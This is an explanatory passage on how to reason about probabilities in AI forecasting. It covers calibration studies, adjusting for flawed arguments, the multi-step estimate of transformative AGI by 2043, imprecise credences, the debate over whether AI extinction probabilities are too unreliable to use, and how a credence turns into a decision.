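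Other experiments asked for ranges. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa described asking Harvard students who had studied the basics of decision analysis to give a low and a high value for unknown quantities. They gave each group different instructions about how sure to be. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) lists the results.

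| Range the students gave | True values that should fall outside | True values that did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% sure to contain the answer | 2% | 46% |
| 99.8% sure to contain the answer | 0.2% | 40% |
| From the minimum to the maximum possible value | None | 47% |
| From "astonishingly low" to "astonishingly high" | Very few | 38% |

The second group had to be ten times as sure as the first, but missed almost as often. So when somebody says "one in a million" instead of "one in a thousand" about a hard question, the extra zeros may mean very little.

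Practice helped somewhat. After Alpert and Raiffa showed some later groups their results and urged them to widen their ranges, misses fell from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in another. But a rule to widen every range wouldn't be enough. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that the error varied a lot between questions and between people.

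Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe a study in which 31 people forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, with the historical figures in front of them. Their ranges should have missed 2% of the true values overall, but missed 42%. On 11 of the questions, they could have avoided every miss by giving the lowest and highest values in the record as their range. They evidently gave their own ideas too much weight relative to the record.

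These experiments don't give an exact correction for forecasts about AI. An experimenter can make people look overconfident by choosing trick questions, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later developed a theory of when overconfidence appears, disappears or reverses. People tend to be underconfident about easy questions. Weather forecasters, who make predictions every day and soon see the results, are mostly well calibrated.

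Forecasting AI in 2100 is hard, and nobody gets feedback on their forecasts. In a business game that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, outcomes fell outside players' extreme ranges 7% of the time for events one day ahead and 32% of the time for events three days ahead. It would be surprising if people did better when forecasting 75 years ahead.

### Doubt about one's own argument

When a calculation gives some event a one in a million chance, that figure assumes the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", then:

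P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives human-level AI this century a one in a million chance. A reader is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and would give human-level AI a 10% chance if it weren't. The reader's credence should be:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

This estimate is a thousand times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the argument's figure had been one in a trillion, the estimate would still be 0.1%.

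Being 99% sure of an argument is already a high level of confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the share of flawed papers must be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

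To estimate the chance of a flaw, they suggest considering an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. One example is an argument that human-level AI will stay too expensive this century. Its theory might be that such AI needs as much computation as a brain, and its model might be a forecast of chip prices. Someone who is 90% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the model if the theory is right, and 99% sure of the calculations should be only about 80% sure of the whole argument. If they would give human-level AI this century the same 10% chance were the argument flawed, their overall credence in it can't be below about 2%.

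The fallback figure depends on what else the person knows, so the formula doesn't make every wild idea plausible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of some mistake in the physics is vastly greater than that, so nobody's overall credence should be that low. But if the argument failed, a disaster could still be extremely unlikely. Human-level AI is different because many experts expect it and several companies are trying to build it, so someone whose argument against it fails has no reason to fall back on a tiny number.

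A second argument can also justify a lower number if it is independent of the first. If the reader above were 99% sure of each of two independent arguments, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. With the same 10% fallback, the chance of human-level AI would then be about 1 in 100,000. Two arguments that both assume AI must work like a brain would not be independent.

Doubt about an argument lowers very high probabilities for the same reason. Suppose someone extrapolates current trends to a 99.9% chance of superintelligence by 2045. If they are 90% sure of the reasoning and would say 30% if it were flawed, their credence should be 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 93%. To remain 99% sure, they could allow at most about a 1.3% chance that the reasoning is flawed. That is a very low chance of error for an argument that depends on predictions about chip supplies, research methods and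 politics over two decades.

Moderate probabilities hardly change. An argument that gives 30%, trusted at 90% and with 20% to fall back on, yields 29%.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster can also arrive at a small number by breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and took this to include physical work and deployment at scale. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

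| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of doing a person's work falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
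| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders take AI seriously. Both expect AGI eventually, and Sanders works at OpenAI and has done well in several forecasting competitions. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. When the probabilities of ten steps are multiplied together, a result of 0.4% means an average of 58% per step, while 10% means 79% and 45% means 92%. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce a hundredfold disagreement about the final probability.

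Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each one, which comes to roughly 2%, and Trump won. A commenter in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper, thought it premature to call this a fallacy. Yudkowsky had relied on two examples, and the other was an estimate about cryonics that nobody can check yet. (One 2% event happening doesn't prove much, either.)

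Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every step is necessary and every probability takes the earlier steps into account. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the steps aren't all necessary, because unexpectedly good progress on one can make up for poor progress on another. For example, if success only requires the sum of five independent numbers to be positive, and each is as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of success is 50%. Someone who assumes all five must be positive will calculate 1 in 32, or about 3%.

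One of the paper's two authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. This is a good answer to the objection that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't answer the example of the five numbers, where each number still has a 50% probability of being positive given that the earlier ones are.

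This objection applies most to the first five steps. If AI needs much less computation than expected, the world needs fewer new chips, and a very capable AI might manage with mediocre robots. The cost step, however, allows for software far more efficient than the brain, as the critic later acknowledged. The objection applies less to the last five steps. For depressions, at least, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted only those severe enough to delay AGI past 2043.

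Their strict definition explains some of the low number, but not most of it. Without the steps for robots and for mass production of chips and power, the answer rises only to 1.4%. The more important disagreement is about the 16% for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second, and use this as their best guide to what AGI needs. The critic replied that AI already matches people on many visual tasks with far less computation than this estimate would suggest. If the brain is a poor guide to what AI needs, the 16% could be much too low.

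The ten-step argument leads to a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Someone who is 80% sure of the argument, and would otherwise put the chance at 20%, should end up at 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4%. That is ten times the argument's figure, even though this person mostly accepts the argument.

### Why not knowing doesn't mean 50%

Two possible outcomes aren't necessarily equally likely. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning is far below 50%. People who give up on such calculations sometimes overlook this and say that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century because it either will or won't.

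The answer also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the options are "before 2050", "between 2050 and 2100" and "not this century", giving each the same probability makes the chance of superintelligence by 2100 two thirds. Listing each decade of the century as a separate option would raise that figure, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Technical quantities have the same problem, because two ways of "assuming nothing" about them can give very different forecasts. Suppose we know only that AGI needs between 1 and 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest systems use. If every amount in that range is equally likely, there is only a 10% chance that 100 times as much will be enough. If the amount is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000 times, the chance is 67%.

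Ignorance doesn't justify 0% either, because somebody who knows almost nothing about AI can still start from a base rate such as Davidson's.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A person may be 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads and 50% sure that the next winner of an unfamiliar foreign league will come from the north of the country. The credences are equal, but the first rests on much better evidence. The philosopher James Joyce argues in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that a single number is often more definite than the evidence allows. He would represent a person's belief by a set of probabilities instead.

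The set is like a committee in which each member has a precise credence and updates it by Bayes's rule. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences in AGI by 2036 run from 5% to 50%, the person thinks AGI by then is no more likely than not, but has no opinion on whether it is more likely than rolling a six with a die.

A range can get wider after new evidence. If everyone on the committee learns something that is five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't, the committee's range moves from 5–50% to 21–83%, so it grows from 45 percentage points wide to 62. A committee that starts with every probability between 0 and 100% still has all of them after the same evidence. Someone who says "it could be anything" and means it can therefore never learn from evidence of this kind.

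Adam Elga objects in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people with ranges can turn down free money. He imagines two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. A person with a single credence will always want at least one of them, because A is worth taking below 60% and B is worth taking above 40%. But suppose a person's range runs from 10% to 80%. A is worth taking at some credences in that range and not at others, and the same is true of B. On the usual view of ranges, the person may then refuse both bets and miss out on a guaranteed $5. Elga argues that no reasonable rule for making decisions with ranges avoids this kind of problem.

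Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person would plan for both bets together. That works if the person knows both bets are coming, as Elga's does, but then they are basing each choice on something other than their credences about the claim. Elga's objection seems right about action, because people have to choose, and their choices will show roughly what number they are using.

Reporting a range beside the number can still be useful. Someone who says "About 25%, but I could be talked into anything from 15% to 40%" is telling listeners how much they expect further argument to matter. The range doesn't mean that there is a true probability of AGI somewhere between 15% and 40%.

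### The case against giving numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works here.

An inductive estimate comes from past cases, such as an insurer's records of car accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. A deductive estimate comes from a reliable theory. Astronomers, for example, can use physics and records of many small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur. No comparable theory exists for AI, which leaves only subjective estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament,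 a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by AI at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a chance close to zero.

They also argue that a track record can't show who is right about very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

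These huge numbers depend on mixing the rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the second forecaster gave 1% to 300 independent events that really had a one in a million chance. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none did. So a few hundred events could be enough to show that 1% was too high. But nobody has a few hundred independent events that resemble extinction by AI, and telling one in a million from one in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of them.

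When they reposted the essay in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the estimates hadn't become more rigorous. They also stressed that they weren't attacking forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable.

Forecasters reply that people already give useful probabilities to one-off events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of Greece leaving the euro and Iran complying with its nuclear agreement. Each event happens at most once, but someone who forecasts hundreds of such events can still build a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics and deny only that the skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

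Another reply is that governments have to act on something. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and experts in risk often have to work with rough, disputed judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. One of their readers made a similar complaint, that it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

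Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, which owes its citizens an explanation. But it doesn't help anyone decide what to believe, because knowing which side has to justify itself doesn't make a belief more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies much less to capabilities than to extinction. AI has reference classes, though poor ones, and several measures of progress with years of data. Forecasters can be scored on next year's benchmark results, and Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of such milestones "more achievable and meaningful". Their point about rare events also matters less, because the disputed probabilities of AGI are mostly moderate. If each event in a set had a 30% chance of happening, about 60 events would usually be enough to show that a forecaster who said 30% was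 better than one who said 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a different problem with forecasts of AGI, which is how the forecasts define it. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of human–machine parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought showed little about whether AI could replace workers.

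The argument about track records applies better to forecasts of superintelligence by 2100. Nobody will be able to score them for decades, and no past invention resembles superintelligence much, so a probability like 60% should carry little authority by itself. Neither should one in a million, and the argument counts even more against that figure because no forecaster could have a track record that supports it.

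### Three models of one date

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics are right that people will use some number anyway, so it helps to know which parts of it matter. For AGI by 2036, base rates and measured progress gave 19%, and the experts' forecasts, corrected for past underestimates, gave 37%. The ten-step estimate was 0.4% for AGI by 2043, so it gives at most 0.4% by 2036.

The ten-step estimate uses a stricter definition, and its steps may not all be necessary, so it could get 10% of the weight and the other two estimates 45% each. The combined estimate is then 25%. The table shows how it changes when one assumption changes.

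| Change | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25% |
| The ten-step estimate gets no weight | 28% |
| All three get equal weight | 19% |
| The ten-step estimate gets 80% of the weight, the others 10% each | 6% |
| The ten steps give 0.04% instead of 0.4% | 25% |
| The likelihood ratio for measured progress is 2 instead of 5 | 21% |
| The likelihood ratio for measured progress is 20 instead of 5 | 39% |
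| The experts' figure is the 2026 panel's 15% | 15% |
| The experts' figure is Metaculus's 60% | 36% |

Making the smallest estimate ten times smaller has no visible effect on the forecast. The forecast depends heavily on how much weight that estimate gets, which experts are chosen, and how strong the evidence from measured progress is. Someone who wants to improve their forecast will therefore gain much more from checking whether the ten steps are necessary than from working out whether they multiply to 0.4% or 0.04%.

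This depends on using the simple average. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 8%, or about 4% if the ten-step argument gives 0.04%. The simple average makes more sense here because the ten-step argument is either roughly sound or badly flawed.

### From a credence to a decision

A credence doesn't have to be high before it is worth acting on. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays on average when:

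credence > C / L

Suppose a city can spend $2 million on a plan for retraining workers that would save $20 million if AGI arrives by 2036 and nothing if it doesn't. The plan is worth funding if the probability of AGI by then is above 10%. A reader who puts that probability at 15% and one who puts it at 39% should both support the plan, so they don't need to agree on the forecast. If the plan cost $6 million, the threshold would be 30%, and only the second reader should support it.

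The calculation also has to include the losses from waiting. If the city could adopt the same plan in 2028 for the same price, it would do better to wait for two more years of evidence about AI. A precaution that takes ten years to prepare doesn't allow such a delay. Some precautions also do harm, and C should include the expected harm.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes an October 2005 survey about pandemic flu. Most of the public health experts gave about a 10% chance that the virus would spread efficiently between people. They also expected it to kill 15% of those who caught it, so a 10% chance was reason enough for concern. A group of technology experts gave higher probabilities, perhaps because they saw how worried the health experts were and assumed the chance was high. People can easily make the same mistake about AI. A researcher who spends a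 career preparing for superintelligence may put its chance at only 10% and think that is enough to justify the work.

Even a probability of 0.1%, the figure from the example of the flawed argument, can justify a small precaution. People insure their homes against fire even though the chance of one in any given year is well under 1%. But it would be a mistake to justify a precaution against a one-in-a-billion risk by multiplying that probability by enormous stakes.

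Philosophers call the difficulty Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. Even if there is only a one in a billion chance he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives. If the victim thinks one in a billion is too high, the stranger can threaten more people. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this has little to do with the debate about AI, where people claim probabilities that are very far from tiny. That is a fair reply for someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 25% chance, but not for someone who gives it a one in a billion chance and wants to act because the stakes are so high.

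Nobody can reliably tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance, yet the expected loss is a thousand times smaller at one in a trillion. We also can't be sure that acting makes things better. Paying the stranger might encourage him, or somebody with real powers might punish people who give in to threats. If paying has a one in a billion chance of preventing the disaster and a one in a billion chance of causing it, the two cancel out, however many people he threatens.
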